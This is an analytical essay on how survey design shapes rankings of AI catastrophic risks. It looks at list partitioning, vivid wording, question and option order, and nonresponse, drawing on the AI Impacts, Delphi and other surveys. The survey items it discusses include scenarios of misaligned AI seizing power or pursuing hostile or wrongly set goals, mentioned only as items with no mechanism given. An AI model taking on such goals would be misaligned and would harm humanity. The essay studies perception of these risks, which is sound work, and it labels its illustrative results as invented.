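| Scenario | What happens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to take over the world | Misalignment |
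| "What failure looks like", part 2 | Many AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically | Misalignment |
| "What failure looks like", part 1 | AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans lose some influence for good | Misalignment |
| War | Humans fight a catastrophic war that would not have been catastrophic without AI | Misuse or structural risk |
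| Misuse | People intentionally use AI to cause a catastrophe outside such a war | Misuse |

The sixth option was "other scenarios". Because the researchers assumed that a catastrophe had happened, someone who put the overall risk at 1% counted as much as someone who put it at 50%.

No listed scenario was clearly ahead. The five medians were close together, and the means lay between 15% and 18%. But when the survey's organisers added up each researcher's answers for the three misalignment scenarios, the median total was 50%. (This is more than the sum of the three medians because medians don't add up the way means do.) A single misalignment item with that total would have been far ahead of the others.

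Misalignment's lead could come from how the list is divided. If someone with no opinion split 100% evenly among the six options, the three misalignment scenarios would again total 50%. On a six-option list with one misalignment scenario and three kinds of misuse, the same person would give misuse 50% and misalignment 17%.

Most of the researchers did have opinions. Nearly all (96%) gave at least one scenario 10% or less, 64% did so for at least three, and every scenario got 70% or more from at least one researcher. Still, their median confidence in their answers was only 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6 (completely certain). Uncertain people may rely more on how a list is divided, so it would be worth repeating the survey with fewer misalignment scenarios and more kinds of misuse.

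The scenarios were also hard to separate. The organisers defined "misuse" to exclude AI-related wars, and defined part 1 of "What failure looks like" to exclude cases in which either of the other misalignment scenarios also occurred, but they still list overlap among the survey's limitations. Two researchers who imagined the same chain of events could have assigned it to different causes.

"Other scenarios" had a higher mean (25%) and a higher median than any listed scenario. This is more striking because support theory predicts that people will underestimate a vague remainder compared with options described to them. Naming the other scenarios might have raised their share further. Some of the researchers described theirs in comments. Most of these scenarios had never been written up publicly, and the rest had received less attention than the five on the list.

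The share for "other" may be partly due to the survey's broad definition of an AI catastrophe as any catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by handling AI differently. This includes a nuclear war in which AI played no part, if a well-designed AI could have prevented it. The organisers meant to include such cases but conceded that the instructions should have made this clearer, and one respondent remembered being unsure about it.

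It's unclear which source would gain if the "other" scenarios were sorted by source. At least a few were variations on the three misalignment scenarios, so misalignment's total could be higher. But the means for war and misuse add up to between 30% and 36%, compared with 45% to 54% for the three misalignment scenarios. If all of the 25% for "other" belonged with war and misuse, their combined total would exceed misalignment's.

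## Vivid and abstract descriptions of a risk

A terrorist group with an engineered virus is easier to picture than an AI system whose goals someone failed to set correctly, although the AI system could do as much damage. If people worry more about what they can picture, misuse could rank above misalignment just because a survey's designers described it more vividly.

### The virus item and the goals item

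AI Impacts included both dangers in its list of eleven scenarios. In their chart of the results, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) label them "AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools (e.g. engineered viruses)" and "A powerful AI system has its goals not set right, causing a catastrophe". The goals item also has an example, in which the system itself develops and uses something powerful. A plainer misalignment item appears lower in the chart. (The labels may be shorter than what respondents read, since those for the survey's AI milestones were summaries.)

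| | Virus item | Goals item | Plainer misalignment item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what is dangerous | Dangerous groups | A powerful AI system | AI systems with the wrong goals |
| Example | Engineered viruses | The system develops and uses something powerful | None |
| Stated outcome | The groups have powerful tools | A catastrophe | Humans have a smaller role in decisions |
| What the AI must be able to do | Help people make the tools | Cause a catastrophe itself | Become very powerful |
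| Place in the chart | 5th | 7th | 10th |

The virus and goals items therefore differ in more than how vivid or abstract they are. Both give an example, but only the goals item mentions a catastrophe, while the virus item ends before anyone is harmed. The virus item's advantages are that it has a human culprit and its example needs no explanation.

The virus item drew substantial or extreme concern from 73% of respondents. Grace and colleagues show the two misalignment items only as bars, without percentages, but their other results limit the possible scores. Every scenario drew that much concern from more than 30% of respondents, and the fifth-highest share was 71%, so the virus item leads the goals item by between 2 and 43 points. They also report in the preprint that only six scenarios passed 50%. The top five are among those six, so at most one of the two misalignment items passed 50%.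 A gap of around 20 points would not be surprising, because the scenario in which automation leaves most people powerless drew 47% and is two places below the goals item in the chart.

The chart appears to rank items by strength of concern, and it places the virus item below economic inequality, although inequality had a slightly lower combined share (71%). This suggests that the virus item does worse when strong answers count for more, which would be unexpected if a frightening example were driving its score.

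The rest of the list gives mixed evidence on the effect of examples. The four scenarios with an example in their label are in first, fifth, sixth and seventh place, and the bottom four have none. But manipulation of public opinion, authoritarian control and inequality took second, third and fourth place without examples. Inequality is about as abstract as any item on the list and has neither a culprit nor a striking event, so vividness clearly isn't necessary for a high score.

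The two misalignment items are a closer comparison, because the same people rated both and in both the danger starts with badly chosen goals. The item that gives an example and describes a catastrophe ranks three places higher. That could be because it is easier to imagine, but a catastrophe is also worse than a smaller role in decisions, so respondents had a good reason to rate it higher.

### How vividness could raise a score

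Psychologists have proposed several ways a description could affect judgments of risk. One is availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether letters such as K appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Most chose the first because words that start with K are easier to think of, although K is more common as the third letter.

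Respondents in October 2023 had recently lived through a pandemic, so "engineered viruses" would have brought real memories to mind. None of them could remember a catastrophe caused by a misaligned AI system, but many would have seen one in a film, and fiction can also make an event easy to imagine. It might make the event seem silly too, so availability doesn't clearly predict whether films would raise or lower the score.

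A story can also seem more probable when it includes a cause. For *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The forecasters gave the combination a higher probability. This is the conjunction fallacy again, since it breaks this rule:

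$$P(\text{invasion and suspension}) \le P(\text{suspension})$$

The invasion made a suspension easier to explain, even though requiring it could only make the prediction less likely to come true.

This effect should raise ratings of the goals item more than the virus item, because "Goals not set right, causing a catastrophe" links a cause to an outcome, while the virus item has no outcome. "Powerful tools (e.g. engineered viruses)" covers every powerful tool, so the example in brackets doesn't make the event narrower, as a conjunction would. But it may lead people to rate the example instead of the category. A researcher who thinks only of viruses leaves out cyberweapons and the other tools the item covers, but may still give it a higher score than one who tries to think about "powerful tools" in general.

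Johnson and colleagues (1993) asked people how much they would pay for insurance, which is closer to a concern rating. The amount depends on how likely people think an event is and how much they dread it, and concern ratings mix likelihood and severity in a similar way. People said they would pay more to insure a flight against terrorism than against death from any cause, although the broader policy also covers terrorism. Like the virus item, terrorism also involves a human culprit.

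In the forecasting and insurance experiments, one description covers everything that the other does, so the narrower one should logically get the lower answer. Neither the virus item nor the goals item covers the other, so scoring the virus item higher isn't a mistake in itself. These experiments can only suggest why its score might be too high.

### Describing AI as if it had a mind

One way to make misalignment more vivid is to write about AI as though it were a person who thinks, wants and decides. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such language changes readers' opinions. Between January and May 2026, they recruited Americans through Prolific and paid them to read seven or eight pages of articles about either large language models or recommendation systems. They excluded people who did badly on a reading test,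 which left 815 participants.

The researchers edited each set of articles into two versions with the same content. One version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading. On loss of control, they reported how far they agreed with statements such as the claim that humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI systems.

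Hou and colleagues compared the average change in the two groups using Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that an effect is absent or negligible. When the researchers combined the data for the two technologies, they found moderate evidence of no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes, including loss of control. The evidence on the remaining outcome, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive.

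For recommendation systems alone, the evidence again favoured no effect on fears of losing control. The evidence was inconclusive for language models, which are closer to what people imagine when they worry about runaway AI.

The results on blame are also relevant because, unlike the goals item, the virus item has a human culprit. Participants read about harms involving AI and ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by how responsible each was. Describing AI in human terms might have led participants to blame the system more, but the combined results favoured no effect.

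A further 97 of the 815 participants read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Their view of AI's effect on society became much more negative, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. They also lost confidence in safety testing. Yet even here the result for loss of control was inconclusive. This group was small, and the statements about control were different before and after reading, so a change in agreement could have come from the statements themselves. (That problem mostly cancels out when comparing the two edited versions, since both groups answered the same questions.)

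Hou and colleagues conclude that the content of a text may matter more than its style. This makes it less likely that a few human-sounding words would move misalignment up a ranking. But their experiment doesn't show that the wording of a survey item has no effect on the ranking. Their participants read neutral articles about how AI works, then judged statements that were the same for everyone. In a survey of risks, the wording varies in the items people rate. A vivid item also usually adds content, such as a virus or a death toll, whereas Hou and colleagues kept the content the same.

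### Risk labels and everyday scenarios

*Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) compared risk labels with concrete scenarios by showing both to the same people. Between November 2024 and February 2025, 139 students, mostly in computer science and data science at one American university, rated their concern about 12 named risks from 1 to 5. They also rated how risky they found ten uses of AI, on another five-point scale. The descriptions of these uses didn't name the risk each was meant to illustrate. For privacy, for example, students read about a smart-home assistant that learns its users' habits.

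The labels averaged 3.70 and the scenarios 2.98. These are the scores for the nine risks with a clear match:

| Risk | Label | Scenario | Scenario score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data security | 3.98 | Smart-home assistant | 3.14 |
| Misinformation | 3.95 | Personalised news feed | 3.29 |
| Security vulnerabilities | 3.83 | Financial adviser | 3.07 |
| Autonomous weapons | 3.81 | Drones that respond to threats | 3.45 |
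| Lack of transparency | 3.81 | Medical diagnosis | 3.17 |
| Job displacement | 3.69 | Factory automation | 2.82 |
| Psychological effects | 3.63 | Personal assistant | 2.38 |
| Social inequality | 3.55 | Adaptive learning | 2.43 |
| Bias | 3.37 | Ranking job applicants | 3.10 |

Every score in the table is lower for the scenario, but this does not necessarily contradict the idea that concrete descriptions raise concern, because the scenarios describe a product and nothing goes wrong in them. A student who worries about privacy in general may reasonably consider a smart-home assistant only a moderate threat to it. Yu and colleagues interpret the gap as a failure to recognise risks in practice, which is possible, but the students may also have judged correctly that these uses are less dangerous than the worst ones they could imagine under each label.

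Yu and colleagues describe the named risks as concrete in their paper's abstract but treat the same labels as abstract in their discussion. The labels are specific about the danger but vague about the situation, whereas their scenarios are specific about the situation but vague about the danger. The virus item in the AI Impacts list is fairly specific about both.

Changing from labels to scenarios altered the risks' ranking as well as their scores. Autonomous weapons rose from a tie for fourth place to first, and bias rose from last to fifth. Misuse scored highest of the 12 labels, at 4.01, but it is unclear which scenario corresponds to it, because Yu and colleagues assign a public surveillance scenario to ethical implications in one table and to misuse in others. That scenario scored 2.90, lower than either label.

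The change in the top-ranked risk may not mean much, because the gaps at the top are small. Only 0.06 points separate the labels for misuse, privacy and misinformation, and each average has a standard error of about 0.1. The wording also differed, since students rated their "concern" about the labels but the "risk" of the scenarios. The larger changes are more convincing. The average rating for psychological effects fell by 1.25 points from label to scenario, compared with 0.36 for autonomous weapons, perhaps because a drone that responds to threats is obviously dangerous even when the danger isn't named.

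Twenty-three students from other fields, such as psychology and game design, responded differently. They averaged only about 3.1 for both the labels and the scenarios. On autonomous weapons, their score rose from 2.74 for the label to 3.61 for the drone scenario, while computer science students' fell from 4.08 to 3.54. With so few people this is only a hint, but it makes sense, because a technical label can bring much more to mind for someone who has studied the subject than for someone who hasn't. If that is right, abstract items could score too low among the public but not among AI researchers.

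None of the 12 labels was misalignment, so the study can't show how a more concrete description would change its rank.

### Reasons to worry more about misuse

The virus item may have scored higher because respondents had good reasons to find it more worrying. Dangerous groups and dangerous viruses already exist, so AI would only have to help such a group make such a virus. The goals item requires a powerful AI system, a mistake in its goals and a failure to stop it before a catastrophe. A respondent might give these steps probabilities of 60%, 40% and 20%, each assuming the earlier ones have happened. The probability of all three is then 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2, or about 5%. The same person could easily think it 25% likely that some group will make a powerful weapon with AI's help. The words "causing a catastrophe" make the outcome in the goals item worse but also less likely. Grace and colleagues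 suggest a similar effect to explain why surveys that used harsher wording about job losses got lower figures.

AI researchers also seemed to have little trouble with the abstract items. Respondents could tick "I don't understand" for any scenario, and Grace and colleagues excluded at most 22 such answers for each. When AI Impacts presented Stuart Russell's argument about AI that gives people exactly what they ask for, only 14% of 1,322 respondents said it didn't point to a real or important problem. The argument is long, and it is abstract apart from its comparisons with a genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas. A badly chosen objective may be a concrete, familiar technical problem for people who train AI systems.

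The researchers surveyed are probably less familiar with viruses. Designing a pathogen is only one step in an attack, and a researcher who doesn't know how hard it is to grow and spread one may overestimate how much AI would help. In that case, respondents would rank the virus item higher partly because it is both easy to imagine and hard to evaluate.

Evidence from specialists in AI safety and governance suggests that misuse loses its lead when both sources are described more fully. The *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* gave the misalignment scenarios an explicit story. One involved an AI system with goals "hostile to humanity", which is far more dramatic than goals "not set right". The researchers surveyed gave misuse and each of these scenarios about the same probability. But they were a different population, and they were assuming that a catastrophe had already happened. That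 assumption removes one of the main reasons to rank misalignment lower, which is doubt that AI will ever be able to cause a catastrophe.

*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post about that survey on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that people tend slightly to worry more about scenarios related to their own field. Availability could explain this, since people can more easily imagine what they often think about. Expertise could explain it equally well, since they may know about dangers that others miss. People may also choose a field because its dangers already worry them.

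### Extinction without a mechanism

Tim van Erven complained that the AI Impacts survey gave no mechanism for extinction. He told Scientific American that the scenarios were also unclear about what the AI could do and when it would be able to do it. He called such vague ideas dangerous because they distract from more ordinary problems that are already urgent. He evidently thinks vagueness makes extinction seem a bigger concern than it should be.

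Vagueness could also lower estimates. A respondent who reads about extinction from "future AI advances" and can't think how it would happen may enter a low number. Respondents gave higher answers to the version that named loss of control, which fits this explanation, although naming a mechanism that respondents find implausible could lower estimates instead.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part, partly because some of them told respondents to assume that AI able to outperform humans at every task would eventually exist. He doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. If he is right, they had more reason to rely on whatever came to mind, which would make vivid wording more influential.

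Judging by their labels, the eleven scenarios didn't include that assumption, so a researcher who doubts that very powerful AI is coming could give the goals item a low score for that reason alone, however vividly AI Impacts described it. Katja Grace replied to the critics that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that the various concerns add up to a case for being careful. Her reply justifies asking about extinction, but it doesn't settle whether the wording was fair to each source of risk.

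### An experiment to separate source from wording

Neither the AI Impacts survey nor the two studies from 2026 varied the source of a risk and the vividness of its description independently. A two-by-two experiment would do this, with four wordings that match as closely as possible:

| | Plain | Vivid |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | People deliberately use a powerful AI system to cause a global catastrophe. | The same sentence, plus: "For example, they use it to design a virus, release it in several cities and kill millions." |
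| Misalignment | A powerful AI system causes a global catastrophe while pursuing a goal that nobody intended. | The same sentence, plus: "For example, it designs a virus, has it released in several cities and kills millions." |

All four versions assume a powerful system and the same outcome, and both vivid versions use the same weapon. The extra sentence in each vivid version is only an example, so it doesn't change which events the item covers. Researchers would randomly divide respondents into four groups, and every group would rate one misuse item and one misalignment item among several unrelated ones. One group would see plain versions of both items, another would see vivid versions of both, and the other two would see one plain and one vivid.

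Here are some invented results, with the share of respondents who are substantially or extremely concerned about misuse given before the share for misalignment:

| | Both plain | Both vivid | Only misuse vivid | Only misalignment vivid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording has no effect | 60, 50 | 60, 50 | 60, 50 | 60, 50 |
| Vividness adds 5 points | 60, 50 | 65, 55 | 65, 50 | 60, 55 |
| Vividness adds 15 points | 60, 50 | 75, 65 | 75, 50 | **60, 65** |
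| Vividness adds 15 points to misalignment only | 60, 50 | **60, 65** | 60, 50 | **60, 65** |

Misalignment leads in the bold cells. When the wordings match, misuse leads by 10 points. If vividness adds only 5 points, it changes the size of that lead but not the order. If it adds 15, a survey designer can put misalignment first by describing it vividly and misuse plainly. Researchers could still find out which source people fear more by describing both in the same style.

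The result in the last row would be harder to handle. Misuse might already be so easy to picture that an example adds nothing, while misalignment gains a lot from one. The order would then depend on whether both items were vivid or both were abstract, and a survey report would have to include both results.

With as many participants as rated the AI Impacts scenarios, about 670 people would see each of the four wordings. That would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 8 points on either source. Smaller effects could still matter when two risks are nearly tied, but detecting them would require a larger sample.

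Adding an example doesn't always change the answers. It made no difference in AI Impacts' question on safety research, although that was an example of research and not of a disaster. When a vivid description does change the answers, researchers could look for the reason by asking respondents how easily they could picture each event, how likely they thought it was and how bad it would be. If the vivid versions were easier to picture and also seemed more likely, availability would be a plausible explanation. If only the estimated harm rose, respondents might have taken "global catastrophe" to mean something milder than the death toll in the vivid version.

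The researchers should also use several examples, such as a virus and an attack on power grids. If they used only the virus, they couldn't tell whether people were responding to vivid descriptions in general or to their memories of a pandemic.

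## The order of options and questions

Two surveys that describe the same risks in the same words can still produce different rankings if they order the options or questions differently. An item's place in a list can affect how often people choose it, and an earlier question can change how people answer a later one. Shuffling the list reduces the first effect but not the second.

### Early items on a list

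People who read a list tend to choose items near the top more often (a primacy effect). When an interviewer reads the list aloud, people tend to choose the last items more often (a recency effect). Duffy, in *Response Order Effects*, describes this as the general pattern in a long history of research, though many experiments have found no effect of order.

Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, proposed that people reading options on a card tend to favor the early ones because they can think about the first item at length, mostly finding reasons to choose it, and have less attention left for the tenth. Early items may also become the standard for judging later ones, and many people stop once they have found an acceptable answer, which psychologists call satisficing. When an interviewer reads the options aloud, each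 new option interrupts thought about the one before, and respondents have the most time to think about the last.

Krosnick and Alwin tested only the prediction about printed cards. In the 1984 General Social Survey, American adults saw a card listing 13 qualities and picked the three most desirable for a child to have. Of those with complete answers, 905 saw the standard order and 446 saw the reverse:

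| Quality | Place on standard card | Picked | Place on reversed card | Picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good manners | 1st | 26.4% | 13th | 10.1% |
| Honest | 3rd | 65.7% | 11th | 48.4% |
| Good judgment | 5th | 38.6% | 9th | 40.8% |
| Obeys parents | 9th | 30.7% | 5th | 36.8% |
| Considerate | 11th | 24.9% | 3rd | 39.5% |
| Good student | 13th | 6.5% | 1st | 16.4% |

Reversing the card moved good manners from fifth most popular to eleventh, and being a good student from twelfth to seventh. Honesty stayed first, but its lead over good judgment shrank from 27 points to less than eight. (The better-educated respondents were more likely to get the standard order, which Krosnick and Alwin think made the effect look smaller than it was.)

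Order made almost no difference when the same people then picked the three least important qualities. By then they knew the list and had three fewer options to consider.

Order had a significant effect on all six qualities at the ends of the card among people with no college education and a low vocabulary score, but on only one among people with some college education and a high score. Differences in sample size explain part of this gap. Krosnick and Alwin also expected stronger primacy in long lists with several almost equally good options, because choosing carefully then takes more effort. Earlier experiments support the prediction about length.

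The Delphi study's top-three question used nearly the same format as the child-qualities card. Its experts were highly educated and had volunteered for a demanding survey, which should weaken any primacy effect. But their list had 24 items, and several of the leading risks were close together.

### The same answer down the column

Rating every item separately stops people from choosing the first acceptable one and ignoring the rest. But a tired respondent can still save effort by giving every risk the same rating. This is especially easy in a grid, with risks down the side and levels of concern across the top, because they can just keep clicking in the same column. The answers look plausible because someone could really be substantially concerned about every risk.

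Suppose 70% of careful respondents are highly concerned about risk A and 50% about risk B. If a quarter of the whole sample ticks "substantial" for every item, the scores become 77.5% and 62.5%. A still ranks first, but its lead shrinks from 20 points to 15. The order could change if people start carefully and tire halfway down the list, because a minor risk near the bottom could then get a high rating just because they had been ticking "substantial" for the items above it.

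At least 39% of the AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey did not give the same rating to every risk, because 86% rated false information a substantial or extreme concern and 47% said the same of automation that leaves most people powerless. As many as 61% could still have given one rating throughout. AI Impacts has published the anonymised responses, so an analyst could count how many did.

A high correlation between ratings can be hard to interpret for the same reason. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 poll in which 403 Americans rated 16 concerns about AI. People who worried more about one concern tended to worry more about the others, with an average correlation of 0.48. Travis M. takes this as evidence of a general level of concern about AI, but people repeating the same answer would produce a similar pattern. However, participants saw one concern at a time, which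 makes repeating an answer less convenient than in a grid.

The Delphi experts had far more to fill in. On average, each claimed expertise in about eight of the 24 risks. For each of those risks, Saeri and colleagues asked how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 industries were, and how responsible each kind of actor was. The average expert was therefore asked for more than 230 ratings on five-point scales. Column-answering was less likely to affect the severity ratings because experts had to divide 100 points among the severity levels, though they could still have repeated one split for several risks.

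### What came before the question

An earlier question can bring to mind something that people then use in a later answer. Someone who has just read about an AI system deceiving its developers may rate loss of control as more worrying. An earlier question can also set a standard of comparison. After estimating the chance of human extinction, someone may find biased hiring software a minor problem. Because the first effect can raise a rating and the second can lower it, the direction of the overall change is hard to predict without a test.

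Some critics thought the AI Impacts survey focused so heavily on extinction that people who disapproved of that focus might have dropped out. Katja Grace replies in the AI Impacts *FAQ* that half the respondents were asked about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction was mentioned even as an example. These risks match the eleven scenarios, which apparently came second in the survey. The question that first mentioned extinction came third.

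Respondents rated the scenarios before they reached the extinction questions, so those questions can't have made the everyday scenarios seem minor by comparison. The order may have lowered the ratings for misalignment, however, because respondents had not yet been prompted to think about extinction.

The AI Impacts survey also works as a question-order experiment. A random half of the respondents rated the scenarios, and then nearly everyone estimated how likely advanced AI was to have an "extremely bad" long-run impact. An analyst could compare the estimates of people who had just rated the scenarios with those of people who hadn't. With about 1,350 people in each group, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points in the share who gave this outcome a probability of at least 10%. AI Impacts does not appear to have published this comparison.

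Question order might help explain why the mean probability of an extremely bad impact fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while the mean for the main extinction question hardly changed. AI Impacts says it changed the order and flow of the questions between those waves. Grace and colleagues also mention new questions on a range of potential risks, which probably included the eleven scenarios. But if rating the scenarios caused the whole fall, and everyone else still averaged 14%, the people who rated them must have averaged about 4%, a gap large enough to find easily in the data.

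Travis M. asked about overall concern both before and after the 16 specific concerns, which could have shown whether reading a long list of dangers makes people more worried. The write-up doesn't give that comparison. It reports only that people who read longer descriptions with examples were not statistically significantly more concerned than people who read short ones.

### What each team shuffled

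| Survey | Reported randomisation | Order of the risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Which questions and wordings each person received | Not stated |
| Delphi study, 2025 | None | Not stated, but possibly the order of the taxonomy |
| Travis M., 2025 | Order of concerns; short or long descriptions | Random for each person |

Grace and colleagues describe in detail how they randomly assigned questions, but do not say whether they shuffled the eleven scenarios. In the caption to their diagram of the survey, they mention further randomisation within some blocks of questions but do not specify which blocks. False information, which ranked first, may therefore also have had the advantage of appearing first.

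AI misinformation also ranked first in the Travis M. poll, which showed each participant the concerns in a random order, so it can come first without an advantage from its position in the list. It was followed by scams and manipulation, then authoritarian control, and superintelligence came 13th. The poll doesn't confirm the researchers' ranking, because it surveyed members of the public and used different descriptions.

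Saeri and colleagues don't mention shuffling the 24 risks in their methods or design notes either. Experts saw numbered labels from the taxonomy, and one referred to risks by number in a comment. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the list ran in taxonomy order, from discrimination to risks involving several AI systems.

If it did, strong primacy can't explain the experts' top concerns. The first three risks on the list would have been toxic content and two kinds of unfair treatment, none of which was among the five most popular choices. Dangerous capabilities was one of those five, even though it would have been 20th. Misalignment would have been 19th, so primacy might have slightly lowered its share of the picks.

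Weapons and cyberattacks would have been listed ninth, four places above power centralization, the runner-up. The child-qualities experiment does not clearly show how much being listed four places earlier helps. Obeying parents and good judgment swapped between fifth and ninth place when the card was reversed. Obedience gained six points in the earlier position, while good judgment did about two points worse there, a difference that chance could explain.

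None of these three surveys reports a split-ballot test of order, in which random halves of a sample see the same AI risks in different orders. The size of order's effect on rankings of AI risk sources is therefore unknown.

The order of the answers to a single question can also matter. Pew Research Center asked 11,201 Americans whether the growing use of AI made them feel more excited or more concerned (*Survey question wording and topline*, 2023). It randomised the order of those two answers but always put "equally concerned and excited" last. Randomising prevents the order from favouring excitement over concern or the reverse, but either could still gain at the expense of the third answer.

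### How large a bonus would reverse a ranking

In the Delphi study, 26.8% of experts picked weapons and cyberattacks and 23.5% picked power centralization. Suppose those are the shares among people who read the whole list, and a new survey puts power centralization at the top. A share $q$ of the new panel picks the top item and stops before reaching weapons. Power centralization then takes the lead if

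$$q+(1-q)\times 0.235>(1-q)\times 0.268$$

This is true when $q$ is above about 3.2%, or nine people in a panel of 272. A 15-point lead would be much safer, since reversing it would take about 13% of the panel. For comparison, good manners gained 16 points and being a good student gained 10 when they were moved from last place on the card to first.

If the designers shuffle the 24 risks for each person, 3.2% of the panel still picks whatever comes first, but each risk comes first for only about one person in 24. Every risk therefore gains about 0.13 points on average, and weapons leads by 3.2 points instead of 3.3.

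Shuffling the options gives each risk roughly the same advantage from being listed early, but it doesn't improve anyone's answer. The people who stopped partway through the list still haven't said which risks worry them most, and their picks add noise across the whole list. Krosnick and Alwin make the same point and suggest reducing the problem at its source by shortening the list or by telling respondents that the question is difficult and needs extra concentration. In an AI survey, though, a shorter list would mean leaving risks out or merging them, which can change the ranking too.

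### Seeing the group's answers

The Delphi experts could also see the group's results and their own earlier answers when they gave their final answers. Saeri and colleagues wanted experts to learn from one another and correct misunderstandings, and kept the answers anonymous to limit conformity and the influence of status. An expert who had misread a definition could give a more accurate final answer after seeing the comments.

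Feedback can also make a ranking steadier without making it more accurate. Suppose three experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 5%, 10% and 30%, for an average of 15%. They see the average and each move halfway towards it, to 10%, 12.5% and 22.5%. The average is still 15%, but the spread has halved, so the estimate looks more certain even though nobody has learned anything about the risk.

When a survey pre-fills each new round with answers from the previous one, any mistake that an expert leaves unchanged carries over into the last round. Any influence that the order of the list had on the first answers can carry over too. Similar results in successive rounds are therefore weaker evidence than similar results from two separate surveys.

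The order of the feedback could also matter. The summary of comments on misalignment, which a language model wrote, begins with experts who expect substantial to severe harm and doesn't mention the doubters until near the end. Anyone who read only the first few lines would have gotten a more alarming impression of the panel's views, although the individual comments were also available.

The experts still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, so they didn't simply converge. But Saeri and colleagues report no comparison with experts who received no feedback or had to start from a blank form. In the last round, a future Delphi study could randomly give some experts the group's results and their own previous answers, others the results and a blank form, and the rest only a blank form. If the three groups' rankings matched, neither the feedback nor the previous answers would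 be likely to explain the result.

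## Who answers, who does not, and how firm a first place is

A ranking of AI risks describes only the people who answered the survey. Most researchers invited to the large surveys didn't answer, and their views might have changed the order. Survey methodologists call this unit nonresponse, as opposed to item nonresponse, where someone takes part but skips a question. A narrow lead could also be due to chance, because another panel of equally qualified people would answer slightly differently and could rank a different risk first.

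### How people came to take part

For the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues had 18,459 working email addresses. They offered $50 to one small random group and nothing to another, found that substantially more of the group offered money replied, and then offered payment to everyone. They also announced the survey in advance, sent at least four reminders and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. 2,778 people, or 15%, replied.

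A survey larger than AI Impacts' had a lower response rate. In the summer of 2024, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers, sent two reminders and offered no payment. Their paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. The AI Impacts *FAQ* gives 4% for the same survey, which matches the 4,260 who remained in the analysis. The 7.6% is the fairer comparison with AI Impacts' own 15%, because both include people who didn't finish. O’Donovan and colleagues received 5,318 completed surveys, a rate of about 5%, compared with about 14% for AI Impacts.

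Response rates also depend on which denominator the organisers choose. In 2019, 524 machine-learning researchers answered at least part of a survey that led to two papers. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a response rate of 17%, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports 20%.

The Delphi panel has no overall response rate because nobody knows how many people saw the open invitations and ignored them. Saeri and colleagues sent 826 trackable invitations, directly or through referrals by other experts, and 163 people (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 of the 272 experts apparently came through a public self-nomination form or outreach in professional networks. Among the 211 experts who gave a region, 79% were from Europe or North America, three were from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two were from Africa.

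### The argument over who stayed away

Thomas Dietterich, who declined the AI Impacts survey, thought many of its questions took the perspective of people worried about extinction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who ask her for more work. She suspected that junior people and people keen to be heard would reply more often.

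The available data support her on seniority. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person they invited. The figure was 61% for people in industry, 66% for women and 84% for people in Asia. *Forecasting AI Progress* describes a similar pattern in 2019, when respondents were cited less than non-respondents and more often worked in universities.

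It is harder to check whether people worried about AI reply more often, because public records don't list opinions. Katja Grace concedes in the AI Impacts *FAQ* that AI safety researchers probably reply more often, since a few wrote to make sure that interested colleagues had received the invitation. But she argues that they are too few to matter much. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and most safety researchers would presumably give that answer.

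She also argues that few people can have left in protest, because about 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end. Even if the least concerned 5% had dropped out and the least concerned 5% of the rest had skipped the extinction question, the median answer would still be 5%. She adds that the median was also 5% among people who had thought little or very little about the subject, and so had no obvious reason to volunteer out of fear.

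The drop-out argument works less well for the previous wave. Grace and colleagues report that only 73% of respondents finished in 2022.

One table in the 2024 preprint probably has two figures swapped, which makes it seem to contradict the argument about interest. It reports that 71% of people who had thought a lot about the subject gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But the same appendix gives both groups a median of 5% for those outcomes, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%. The 71% probably belongs to extremely *good* outcomes, for which the table gives 41%. Figures of 41% and 34% for extremely bad outcomes would fit both the medians and the 38% of all respondents who gave those outcomes at least a 10% chance.

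A 2019 survey by different organisers provides some contrary evidence. Grace and colleagues report that its median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in the AI Impacts surveys before and after it. Different people took part, so selection could explain the gap, but so could chance or other differences between the surveys.

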